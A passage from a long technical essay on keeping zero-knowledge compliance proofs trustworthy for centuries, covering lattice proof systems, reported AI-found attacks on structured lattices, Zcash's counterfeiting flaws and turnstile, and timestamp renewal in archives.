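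The mathematics is easy to implement incorrectly. Wong and Raikos's series describes three LaBRADOR implementations whose soundness had fallen drastically, in the worst case to a single bit, which gives a cheating prover an even chance of success. Their programmers had chosen parameters that look reasonable in many lattice protocols, such as a power-of-two modulus. Modulo 16, for example, an error of 8 becomes zero when multiplied by any even number, so a check that multiplies the error by a random number misses it half the time.

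### Size and speed against hash-based proofs

The strongest commercial case for lattices comes from researchers at a16z crypto, which invests in this field and develops Jolt, a zkVM. The new version, Lattice Jolt, replaces Jolt's elliptic curves with Akita, a commitment scheme that relies on Module-SIS and targets 128 bits of security. a16z crypto reports that Lattice Jolt proves over 2 million processor steps a second on a laptop, about twice as many as the curve-based version, and over 10 million with the laptop's graphics chip. Most of the gain comes from using 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones. Committing to a list also takes little computation when most of its entries are zero or small, as they usually are in Jolt.

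Lattice Jolt's proofs are smaller than 100 kilobytes, while a16z crypto gives a range of 200 to 600 or more for other post-quantum zkVMs. The test version of OpenVM 2.0 is below that range, with a hash-based proof of 140 KiB, though at 100 bits of provable security. Lattice Jolt also loses less security on long computations. For a billion steps, the chance of a lucky challenge reduces its security by only about 5 bits, compared with 30 for a hash-based system.

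The researchers expect proofs to move from hashes to lattices, as digital signatures are doing. ML-DSA, the US lattice standard for signatures, is displacing hash-based signatures that are several times as long. The forecast is reasonable for blockchains and websites, which send signatures constantly and gain from every kilobyte saved. It has little bearing on the regulator, whose 110,000 proofs would take up 11 gigabytes with Lattice Jolt and only 16 with OpenVM.

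The difference in speed may not last either. Justin Thaler, who leads Jolt's development and wrote the textbook on proof systems quoted earlier, expects the lattice version and a forthcoming hash-based version to run at similar speeds, 5 to 10 million steps a second on a laptop's main processor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026) reports this forecast and a proof size of several hundred kilobytes for the hash-based version. For an operator choosing within the Jolt family, smaller proofs would then be the main practical advantage of the lattice version.

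### What keeps the private data secret

Lattice Jolt was not zero-knowledge when a16z crypto released it, so an operator could not yet use it for confidential filings. Thaler says a forthcoming private version will protect the data behind a saved proof even if someone breaks the lattice problem decades later. If so, its secrecy would last as long as Groth16's.

Some lattice proofs are shorter because they offer weaker secrecy. *LUNA+* (Kume, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4.22-kilobyte proof for a circuit of 65,536 equations. The earlier LUNA system took 5.60 kilobytes because it added enough random noise to hide the data statistically, without a hardness assumption for that step. LUNA+ uses less noise and relies on the hardness of a variant of Module-LWE to keep the data private. If someone solves that problem, the private data behind old proofs may be exposed. Saving 1.38 kilobytes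 on each of 110,000 proofs would free about 150 megabytes, which is too little to justify a permanent risk to the operator's data.

Another drawback of LUNA+ for an archive is that only a verifier with a secret key can check its proofs. Later officials would need that key, and anyone else who obtained it might be able to forge proofs.

As with Groth16, the witness needs separate protection. Encrypting it with keys agreed through ML-KEM may not protect it permanently, because ML-KEM's security also depends on a lattice problem being hard.

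### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices produced by unreleased versions of its Claude models. The most important one describes a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices. Two weeks earlier, the company had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers that assessed the results.

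CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the ring, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. As Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the structure and treated these lattices like any others.

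As an invented example, suppose that for some fixed rank the older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16(log₂ n)²) steps. The table gives the exponents.

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,304 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,704 |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

The new attack is impractical at degree 256 and becomes faster than the older one somewhere between degrees 4,096 and 8,192, where both require far more computation than any conceivable computer could perform.

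The real attack is even less practical than the one in the table. CIRG says it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson points out that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. Raising k therefore moves a scheme away from the cases where the attack works best.

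Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote that structured lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a more cautious update, he wrote that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the attack's dependence on rank. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future but leaves open whether this will make any practical system easier to break. Anthropic told Reuters that its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen, though it also concluded that the method could not become a practical threat.

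NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. CIRG gives a good reason to continue: breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than this attack requires. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each one easy to replace.

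CIRG says the other three papers strengthen the theory behind cryptography that uses unstructured lattices, and counts this as meaningful evidence that such cryptography is secure against quantum computers. Anthropic also reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, whether structured or unstructured. A failed search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it, so CIRG asks AI companies to disclose what they tried and how hard they tried.

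### Whether the attack reaches proof systems

CIRG's statement mentions versions of LWE, the problem behind lattice encryption, while most lattice proofs rely on SIS. But EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026) reports that a16z crypto says the algorithm also targets Module-SIS. The firm has a commercial reason to say otherwise, so the admission is credible. Thaler, also a CIRG member, says the estimated security of Jolt's current settings has not changed.

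The ring matters as much as the problem, because the algorithm works on power-of-two cyclotomic rings. LaBRADOR's published parameters use one of degree 64. This low degree probably helps the defender. A table with 1,024 rows needs a rank k of 16 at degree n = 64, but only 4 at degree 256. If poly(k) were k, the exponent k(log₂ n)² would be 576 at degree 64 and 256 at degree 256, ignoring constants. The actual polynomial may well widen the gap.

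This attack also matters to an archive because many proofs may share the same public table A, even though a lattice system has no trapdoor to destroy. Someone who found enough short solutions for that table could open any commitment made with it in more than one way, and so could forge many proofs with one very long computation. In a structured lattice, shifting one short solution the way the columns above are shifted immediately gives others. The regulator could limit the damage by requiring a new table every year, generated from a hash of the date. An attacker would then probably have to repeat most of the work for each year's proofs.

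### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month before Anthropic's papers, another result had led to non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. It concerns logical formulas of yes-or-no variables in which each clause involves at most k variables (a different k from the rank). Checking whether a formula can be true by trying every setting of its N variables takes 2ᴺ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), even for k = 3, every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cN) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had relied on ETH for more than two decades to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms.

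On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The model's algorithm counts the settings that satisfy such a formula in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than N. In a note published the next day, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the statement that OpenAI had verified with Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

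Szeider also calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm that disproved the hypothesis does better than exhaustive search. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A better version in an appendix still does so below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so both versions are exhaustive searches on any formula that fits in a computer.

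Cryptographers soon applied the result to lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The derivation turns LWE on a structured lattice into a network of yes-or-no constraints, then applies the theorem behind OpenAI's refutation. The resulting attack runs in time 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N is the number of connections in the network. In the simplest case, the secret consists of zeros and ones and the errors are small.

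Even without Szeider's threshold, the saving would be too small to matter at practical sizes. For a 256-bit secret with errors that can take four values, the derivation needs a network of roughly 1,024 connections. The square root of log₂ 1,024 is about 3.2, so the exponent is about 324, ignoring constants, compared with at most 256 for guessing the secret directly. According to the document, astronomical cutoffs rule out any concrete size at which the attack would be faster.

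The refutation doesn't endanger hash functions of practical size either. An attacker can write SHA-256 as a logical formula, but the formula has tens of thousands of variables. Dividing that number by 4 or 5 still leaves an exponent far above 256.

### What an asymptotic break means over centuries

"Hard" has two meanings in cryptography. A problem is asymptotically hard if the computation needed for every attack grows very quickly with the size of the problem. A particular scheme is concretely hard to break if the best attack at its actual size needs too much computation to carry out. ETH was an asymptotic claim, so one algorithm could disprove it without making any formula of practical size easier to solve. The 2016 attack on BN254, by contrast, reduced concrete hardness by removing about 28 bits of security from a curve already in use.

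An asymptotic break mainly threatens plans to keep proofs secure for longer by using larger parameters. In the invented example above, raising the degree from 8,192 to 16,384 doubles the exponent of the older attack but raises that of the new one by only 16 percent, from 2,704 to 3,136. Designers therefore cannot count on each doubling of the degree to double the bits of security. For structured lattices, raising the rank is now the better choice, at least until someone improves the attack.

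Anthropic's algorithm also shows attackers where to look, because it gets its advantage from the symmetry that makes these schemes efficient. Hundreds of researchers will now try to reduce the computation it needs. They may fail for decades, but the regulator can't assume that they will fail for 300 years, and should plan to replace any structured-lattice proof within a few decades. ETH's refutation is much less urgent, because the algorithm has to improve enormously before it can help a forger.

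A year of AI-assisted research offers some evidence about how quickly attacks can appear. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, attacked HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation but that nobody had deployed. It recovered keys that could sign from two public HAWK-256 test keys in a few hours on one server. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to break the same scheme by another route.

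Experts refuted other claimed attacks. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts found fatal flaws in a paper published that spring. One of them, Daniel Apon, showed that the quantity the paper attacked in ML-KEM did not depend on the secret key. Keyfactor, a security company, describes another claimed quantum attack, which Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted in about two weeks. A regulator that began an expensive migration after every alarming paper would have wasted a lot of money in 2026. Waiting a few weeks for expert review carries little risk when the claimed attack needs a machine that doesn't exist.

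Many schemes also fail without anyone solving the hard problem they rest on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions, most of them lattice-based. One was a commitment that can be opened to any message, so it doesn't bind its user to the original one. Each fault was in what the designers had built on top of the hardness assumption. A new proof system therefore needs years of scrutiny of its own, even if it rests on an old problem.

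Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who is more hopeful. Green's view is that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at a convenient time, while the world is still choosing its new standards. In the best case, the problems that survive attack will deserve more confidence than they do now. This is plausible for the next few decades, and it is also a reason for an archive not to commit to a single lattice scheme yet.

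### Paying for unstructured lattices

Aaronson says that when NIST chose structured lattices, he asked why designers did not accept larger keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever shortcut, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. In November, Anthropic's models found a new attack on structured lattices but none on unstructured ones, which supports his concern.

For encryption, using unstructured lattices adds a modest amount of data. FrodoKEM, the best-known such scheme, has public keys of about 9.6 kilobytes at its lowest security level, compared with 0.8 kilobytes for ML-KEM. The difference would matter for a web server that makes millions of connections a day, but not for an operator sending one witness a day to an archive. Nobody can make a witness secret again once its encryption is broken, so the regulator should probably require an unstructured scheme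 for encrypting witnesses, combined with a second scheme from a different family.

Proofs are harder to build without structure. Multiplying by a large unstructured table takes much longer, and the verifier has far fewer challenges to choose from. A challenge in a ring can be a polynomial with dozens of small coefficients, but without a ring it has to be a small whole number. If the only choices are −1, 0 and 1, a cheating prover can guess the challenge one time in three, and it takes 81 separate challenges to bring the chance of successful cheating below 2⁻¹²⁸. The prover then has to send or compress 81 folded lists instead of one.

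Attacks on unstructured lattices have also improved somewhat. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can solve unstructured LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps for some ranges of parameters, where n is now the number of unknowns and the exponent leaves out a constant. For 1,024 unknowns, ln ln n is about 1.9, and the algorithm needs a similarly enormous amount of memory, so the result is again mainly asymptotic. The proof does not directly cover ML-KEM, because the repeated entries in a structured table break a step in the analysis. The result shows that unstructured lattices can have shortcuts of their own, but it is not evidence that structure makes ML-KEM safer.

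For filed proofs, a hash-based system with Keccak and conservative parameters is a better way to avoid the symmetry of structured lattices than an unstructured lattice proof, because developers have far more experience with such systems. A lattice proof could still be useful as a second proof in each day's file. If both proofs cover the same statement and the same committed data, and the regulator accepts the file only when both pass, a forger has to break both systems. Both proofs would have to be zero-knowledge, and at the sizes given above, they would together take up about 27 gigabytes over 300 years.

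## The Zcash flaws and the question of whether past proofs were forged

Researchers found a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, in 2018 and another in May 2026. Either flaw would have let an attacker forge proofs and create money from nothing without solving a hard mathematical problem. Both had been in the live system for more than a year before anyone reported them, and any forged proofs from those periods would look the same as honest ones.

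### What a shielded pool proves

Zcash holds money either at public addresses, as Bitcoin does, or in shielded pools, which hide amounts and owners. Inside a pool, money is held as private records called notes, and the blockchain stores only a commitment to each note. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), an owner spends a note by publishing a nullifier, a number computed from the note and a secret key, together with a SNARK proof. The proof shows that the spender owns the note, that the nullifier is the right one for it, and that the amounts balance. Computers on the network check the proof and reject any nullifier that has appeared before, which should stop anyone from spending a note twice.

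Suppose someone spends a note worth 5 coins and creates two new notes worth 3 and 2. The network receives a nullifier, two commitments and a proof, none of which reveals the amounts. If the spender could forge the proof, the new notes might be worth 3 and 2 million, and the transaction would look normal. Nobody could detect the extra coins by adding up the notes in the shielded pool, as anyone can do with the coins in Bitcoin.

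### Surplus points in the 2016 parameters

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, found the first flaw on 1 March 2018. He was preparing a conference talk for the next day, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). The mistake was in the academic paper that described Zcash's original proof system.

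Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) explains that the paper's setup procedure produced extra points that honest provers don't need. With these points, a dishonest prover could bypass one of the verifier's consistency checks, much as they could with the point (1/δ)G in Groth16, and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another.

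A forger didn't need the trapdoor, so it made no difference whether the six participants in the 2016 ceremony had destroyed their secret numbers. Zcash's software left the surplus points out of the parameter files it gave to users, but the points appeared in the ceremony's transcript, which the company published soon after Zcash's launch.

Experts had several chances to notice the flaw. In 2015 Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research found a different error in the same paper and pointed out that the system had no security proof of its own. The company's cryptographers later tried to write a proof and still missed the flaw.

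### Withdrawing the transcript

Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe, and they told the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, and the chief technology officer. The four kept the flaw secret for eight months. The company deleted the transcript from its public site and claimed the deletion was an accident. Bowe and Wilcox kept an encrypted backup for a while, one holding the key and the other the drive, and then decided to destroy it.

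Zcash's Sapling upgrade removed the flaw on 28 October 2018 by moving the old pool to Groth16 with new parameters. The upgrade had other benefits, so the company did not have to explain the change. In November the company warned two other affected projects, Horizen and Komodo, without giving them the details. Bowe rebuilt the transcript from DVDs collected from the ceremony's participants and put it back online. The company disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019.

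Deleting the transcript probably protected users, because a forger needed it and few people had downloaded it. But for more than eight months, newcomers could not check the ceremony, and the company misled anyone who asked why. Admitting that it had withdrawn the transcript for security reasons would have shown attackers where to look. A regulator that publishes its own ceremony transcripts could face the same conflict between safety and an open record.

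The regulator can limit the harm of a withdrawal by publishing a hash of each transcript at the start and depositing sealed copies with several archives. It can then restore a withdrawn file later, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that the file is the original. Zcash's public record had less protection. After the company destroyed its backup, the record depended on a set of old DVDs and any copies that strangers had kept.

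### A missing equation in Orchard

Orchard, the shielded pool that Zcash opened in May 2022, had a flaw in its circuit. Its proof system, Halo 2, needs no trusted setup, so there was no trapdoor to leak and no ceremony transcript to withdraw.

An Orchard address comes from multiplying a particular curve point by one of the owner's secret keys. The circuit repeats this multiplication to confirm that the spender is using the right keys, which determine the nullifier. BlockSec traces the flaw to a missing equation that would have forced the point used inside the multiplication to match the real one.

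Suppose, in ordinary numbers, that the address is 190, the product of a key of 38 and a point of 5. If the point must be 5, only a key of 38 gives 190. A spender who can replace the point can reach 190 with a key of 19 and a point of 10, or a key of 10 and a point of 19. Each false key gives the same note a different nullifier, so the network doesn't detect the second spend. Letting the spender replace the point is the same kind of error as leaving out the equation that forces b₀ to be 0 or 1 in the fair-lending circuit described earlier.

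The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that Shielded Labs, one of the organisations that develop Zcash, had hired him in April to look for such problems. He was reviewing the Orchard circuit with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, released the day before. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. BlockSec reports that audits of the circuit with older AI models had missed the flaw.

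Hornby reported it the same day to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers maintain much of the code. The developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, describes two emergency changes to the network's rules:

- **2 June:** a soft fork, which tightens the existing rules, disabled Orchard altogether. The developers did this first because a direct patch would have shown attackers where the flaw was. The first attempt failed, and a second succeeded about two hours behind schedule.
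- **3 June:** a hard fork, which replaces rules in a way that old software can't follow, installed the corrected circuit and reopened Orchard.

The public learned about the flaw on 4 June, six days after Hornby found it. The same process had taken eleven months in 2018 and 2019. The disclosure hurt Zcash's price. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* (2026) reports that it fell from about $630 to $303, although nobody had shown that any coin was counterfeit.

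### Four years of proofs that nobody can sort

Wilcox and colleagues state that cryptography alone cannot settle whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. They consider exploitation unlikely because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, and Hornby found it only by searching deliberately with the newest tools. Electric Coin Company made a similar argument in 2019.

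This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. The flaw was clearly hard to find before May 2026, though anyone who found it had a strong financial reason to keep it secret. The developers' statement that there is "no evidence" of exploitation adds little, because a forged spend inside the pool would leave none.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, treats this uncertainty as an argument against blockchains in general. One of his readers objected that other blockchains let people audit the supply of coins, which is true of Bitcoin because it publishes transaction amounts. The uncertainty comes from hiding the data, and an archive of zero-knowledge compliance proofs hides its data too.

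Reliable dates protect an archive against a later break, but not against this kind of flaw. Every Orchard transaction has a reliable date on the blockchain, but a forger could have made a false transaction on any day from May 2022 onwards. A regulator that found a similar error in its circuit after four years would have to doubt about 1,460 daily proofs from each operator, even though they were all correctly dated.

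Such errors may also be common over a long period. Zcash has existed for about ten years, and for roughly six of them at least one of its pools would have accepted forged proofs. At two flaws a decade, a 300-year archive would have 60. Better checking should greatly reduce that number, but planning for none would be optimistic.

### Counting coins at the turnstile

Zcash has one check that does not depend on its proofs. Amounts are private inside a shielded pool, but a transaction that moves coins into or out of it must state how many. The network subtracts total outflows from total inflows, so each pool's balance is public. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* describes the turnstile, the rule that a pool can never release more coins than have entered it. The Zcash Foundation, which develops one of the main programs for running the network, says every computer must reject any block (a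 batch of transactions) that would make a shielded pool's balance negative.

In 2018 the company could only watch the old pool's balance for signs of trouble. *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) set out the formal rule 20 days after the company disclosed the first flaw.

Suppose honest users deposit 100 coins in a new pool and a forger then creates 50 more.

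| Event | Public balance | Coins inside, including counterfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users deposit 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The forger creates 50 | 100 | 150 |
| The forger withdraws 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest users withdraw 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Someone tries to withdraw 1 more | Would be −1, so the network refuses | 50 |

The first public sign of the forgery appears in the last row, possibly years after the forger has left. The turnstile keeps the total number of coins outside the pool correct, whatever happens inside, but it does not prevent counterfeit coins from leaving. ZODL describes genuine coins passing through while counterfeits remain stranded, but in this example the stranded coins belong to honest users. Galaxy Research, which analyses cryptocurrencies for investors, more accurately warns that any shortfall falls on whoever leaves last.

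New deposits can also hide a shortfall. If users had deposited another 30 coins before the last row, 30 more could have left without taking the pool below zero. A busy pool that people trust may never come close to zero, and BlockSec notes that a forger could withdraw small amounts over a long time without reaching that limit.

### Ironwood and the closing of Orchard

By 8 June, Zcash's developers had agreed to close Orchard to new money and open a successor called Ironwood, which uses the corrected circuit. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 28 July. Owners can no longer pay one another inside Orchard. ZODL says they can only move their coins to Ironwood, but according to the Zcash Foundation's software documentation page *orchard_value_balance_non_negative*, they can also withdraw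 them to public addresses. The turnstile counts coins that leave Orchard by either route.

In Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Wilcox distinguishes the claim that nobody ever created counterfeit coins from the claim that the current supply is sound, which he considers more important. Many people had confused the two. Closing Orchard secures the current supply immediately. Orchard's balance can now only fall, any excess coins can no longer circulate inside it, and anyone running the software can confirm that no more than the correct total, about 16 million coins, is in use.

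Whether anyone created counterfeits is much harder to establish. Galaxy Research puts Orchard's balance at about 3.66 million coins, worth roughly $1.7 billion, when Ironwood opened. By 30 July, about 410,000 coins were in Ironwood and 3.29 million remained in Orchard. The turnstile had not yet tested for counterfeits, because a shortfall of up to 3.29 million coins would still have been invisible.

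Orchard could empty without the turnstile blocking anyone even if someone had forged coins. Galaxy Research argues that this outcome would prove that nobody used the flaw, but ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* expects that some owners have lost their keys for good, so their coins will never leave. If 200,000 coins are lost, a forger could withdraw 200,000 counterfeits and leave exactly enough for everyone else, so the turnstile would never block a withdrawal. A balance of zero would then be a sign of forgery, because the balance should otherwise stop at 200,000.

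Owners also have a reason to delay. Leaving early protects them from a shortfall, but the amount each owner moves becomes public, and the first to arrive in Ironwood have fewer people to hide among.

To prevent another flaw of this kind, the developers had Ironwood formally verified, which means expressing its design in mathematics and proving that it has the right properties. Bowe said that this eliminated every source of undetectable counterfeiting bugs. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* makes a narrower claim. It explains that the proof covers the design but not every line of code, and that it depends on the usual cryptographic assumptions. Halo 2 relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could still forge Ironwood's proofs. The turnstile would still limit the damage, because it only adds and subtracts public numbers.

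### Which compliance rules have an independent total

The turnstile works because coins should not multiply inside a pool, they can enter or leave only where everyone can count them, and the count does not use the proofs. For a regulator to check a batch of old compliance proofs without trusting them, the rule similarly needs a quantity that changes only by what enters or leaves, a boundary where every crossing is visible, and someone other than the operator to do the measuring.

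A limit on total computation comes fairly close. Suppose an operator's proofs for one day describe work that should have used 180 megawatt-hours, and cooling and other equipment normally use another 40. If the electricity company's meter recorded 260, the site used 40 megawatt-hours that the operator has not explained. The meter reading remains useful even if every proof system of the period later fails, as long as someone stored a dated copy outside the operator's control.

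The number of chips gives a cruder limit. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²³ operations in a day. If the day's proofs account for 5 × 10²³ of these, the operator cannot have hidden more than about 3.6 × 10²³. Much of that gap may be unused capacity, since chips rarely run at full speed all day.

Physical totals are less exact than a balance of coins. If the regulator can reconcile a site's electricity only to within 1 percent, an operator could hide 1 percent of its computation every day, or more than three and a half days' worth a year, much as a forger could withdraw counterfeit coins in small amounts. An operator could also run the forbidden work on chips in another building, whereas a coin in Orchard can't be anywhere else. The regulator would need to compare the chips on site with the manufacturers' sales records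 and trace any that were missing.

Many important rules concern what a computation did, and no physical total reveals that.

| Rule | Independent total | What a forger could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation stays below a limit | Metered electricity | Amounts within the margin of error, or work at another site |
| The operator uses only registered chips | Sales records and a physical count | What the chips computed |
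| A lender approves different groups at similar rates | Public records of the loans it made, for approvals only | Rejected applications, or the use of an unapproved model |
| Training leaves out forbidden data | None | Everything |
| A safety filter checks every answer | None | Everything |

A model trained on forbidden data may use as much electricity as one trained on permitted data. For the last two rules, a forged proof would be as hard to detect as a counterfeit coin that never leaves its pool. Filing a second proof from a different proof system would not help if both systems used the same faulty circuit.

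The regulator does have one advantage over Zcash, because it knows who filed each proof. Nobody knows who made most of the transactions in Orchard, so nobody can ask the senders to prove them again. If the regulator finds an error in a circuit, it can order the operator to re-prove every affected statement with the corrected circuit, using the stored witness and the original commitment. A false statement would fail, because the commitment stops the operator from substituting better data.

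This only works while the operator exists and still has the witness. An operator that can't produce a new proof may have forged the old one or may have lost a file, and the regulator can't tell which. For rules without an independent total, the regulator should require operators to deposit encrypted witnesses with an independent archive on the day they file, and treat a missing deposit as a breach in itself.

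## Archives that renew their evidence before it weakens

An archive that accepts deposits for 300 years must be able to show when each file arrived, usually with a timestamp. A timestamping service receives only the file's hash, adds the date and signs the two together. But signatures and hash functions weaken with age, and a timestamp from 2030 may prove nothing by 2130. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed timestamping the old evidence again under a newer scheme before the old one fails, and archives still use this method.

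### A condition on dates

Suppose C is the timestamp of a document D. While C's scheme is still secure, the owner obtains a new timestamp on D and C together. If the old scheme later fails, forgers can produce timestamps that look just like C, with any date they want. But C remains good evidence, because the new timestamp shows that C already existed when only the real service could have made it. The same reasoning applies to any evidence that was hard to forge when it was timestamped, including digital signatures and compliance proofs.

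Let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the dates of successive timestamps, and let b₁, b₂, …, bₙ be the dates on which their schemes fail. Someone who checks the record at time v can trust the date t₁ if

t₂ < b₁, t₃ < b₂, …, tₙ < bₙ₋₁ and v < bₙ.

The table gives an invented chain of four schemes.

| Scheme | Date of timestamp | Scheme fails | Next timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2048 | 2045, in time |
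| B | 2045 | 2070 | 2066, in time |
| C | 2066 | 2090 | 2088, in time |
| D | 2088 | Still sound in 2100 | Not yet needed |

A court that examines this record in 2100 can accept the date 2030, although three of the four schemes have failed.

Suppose the archivist was late and obtained the C timestamp in 2073, three years after B failed. In 2071 a forger could have written a new document, forged an A timestamp dated 2030 and a B timestamp dated 2045, and later obtained a genuine C timestamp. The forger's record would look the same as the archivist's, so the court could conclude only that the document existed by 2073. No later renewal could prove that it existed during the preceding 43 years. The delay would have been harmless if A had still been sound in 2073, because the C timestamp also covers the A timestamp.

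### What a renewal has to cover

Haber and Stornetta's first paper on timestamps, from 1991, suggested renewing the timestamp without the document. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by including the document in the renewal. A timestamp contains only the document's hash, so if somebody later finds a different document with the same hash, the timestamp and any renewals of the timestamp alone fit both documents. Renewing the timestamp and document together ties the date to one document under the new hash function.

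A protocol that Haber and Stornetta patented in 1994 had a related flaw. Al-Riyami and Mitchell, in *Renewing Cryptographic Timestamps*, point out that its original timestamp covers a document M joined to some extra data X, which the client chooses, while the renewal covers only M. An attacker could exploit the difference as follows:

1. In 2030 the attacker obtains a timestamp on a harmless M and X.
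2. In 2045, while both hash functions are sound, the attacker requests a renewal but submits a different document, M′. The service sees only a hash and can't tell.
3. In 2050 the old hash function fails badly enough for the attacker to find extra data X′ such that M′ and X′ together have the same old hash as M and X.

The attacker now has a record that dates M′ to 2030, although the renewal came five years before the failure. To prevent this, the client must submit exactly the same bytes each time.

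### The two renewals in the Evidence Record Syntax

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned the method into an internet standard. An evidence record holds all the timestamps for a document in order, along with the hash values needed to check them. To save work, an archive can put many documents into one Merkle tree and obtain a timestamp for the root alone. The hash function then links each document to the root, and the service's signature links the root to a date. The standard has a separate procedure for each link:

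- **Timestamp renewal** is for a signature scheme that is weakening or a certificate that is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and obtains a new one for it.
- **Hash-tree renewal** is for a weakening hash function. The archive chooses a new function H and computes H(H(d) ‖ H(E)) for each document d, where E is the document's earlier evidence and ‖ means joining two strings. It then builds a new tree from these values and obtains a timestamp for its root.

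Only hash-tree renewal requires access to every document. When a signature scheme weakens, the old hash function still ties each document to the old root, so the archive only has to preserve the root's date. When the hash function weakens, somebody may soon be able to produce a different document that fits the old tree, and dating the root again would not show which document was the original. The archive therefore has to read every document again while the old function can still identify the right ones.

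Rehashing witnesses can take far longer than rehashing proofs. One operator's 110,000 daily proofs take up about 16 gigabytes at OpenVM's size, and a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would process them in about half a minute. If each day's witness takes up 10 gigabytes, the witnesses total 1.1 petabytes and the same computer would need about 25 days. Several machines can share the job, but they have to finish before the old hash function fails.

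An evidence record protects the exact bytes that the archive stored, so an archive that moves an encrypted file to a stronger cipher loses the link to the old date. Gondrom and colleagues suggest keeping the information needed to reproduce the original encrypted file exactly, or having a notary vouch for the conversion. The regulator should decide how to handle this before it accepts its first encrypted witness.

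The widely used open-source library Bouncy Castle already supports both renewal procedures, which it documents in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. *Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* (Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011) defines an XML version of the format.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 aged

In 1992 Bayer and colleagues cited Ronald Rivest's MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure. Hans Dobbertin published an MD4 collision (two different inputs with the same hash) in 1996, though MD4's successors lasted longer.

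| Hash function | Published | First public collision | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 1990 | 1996 | 6 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 22 |

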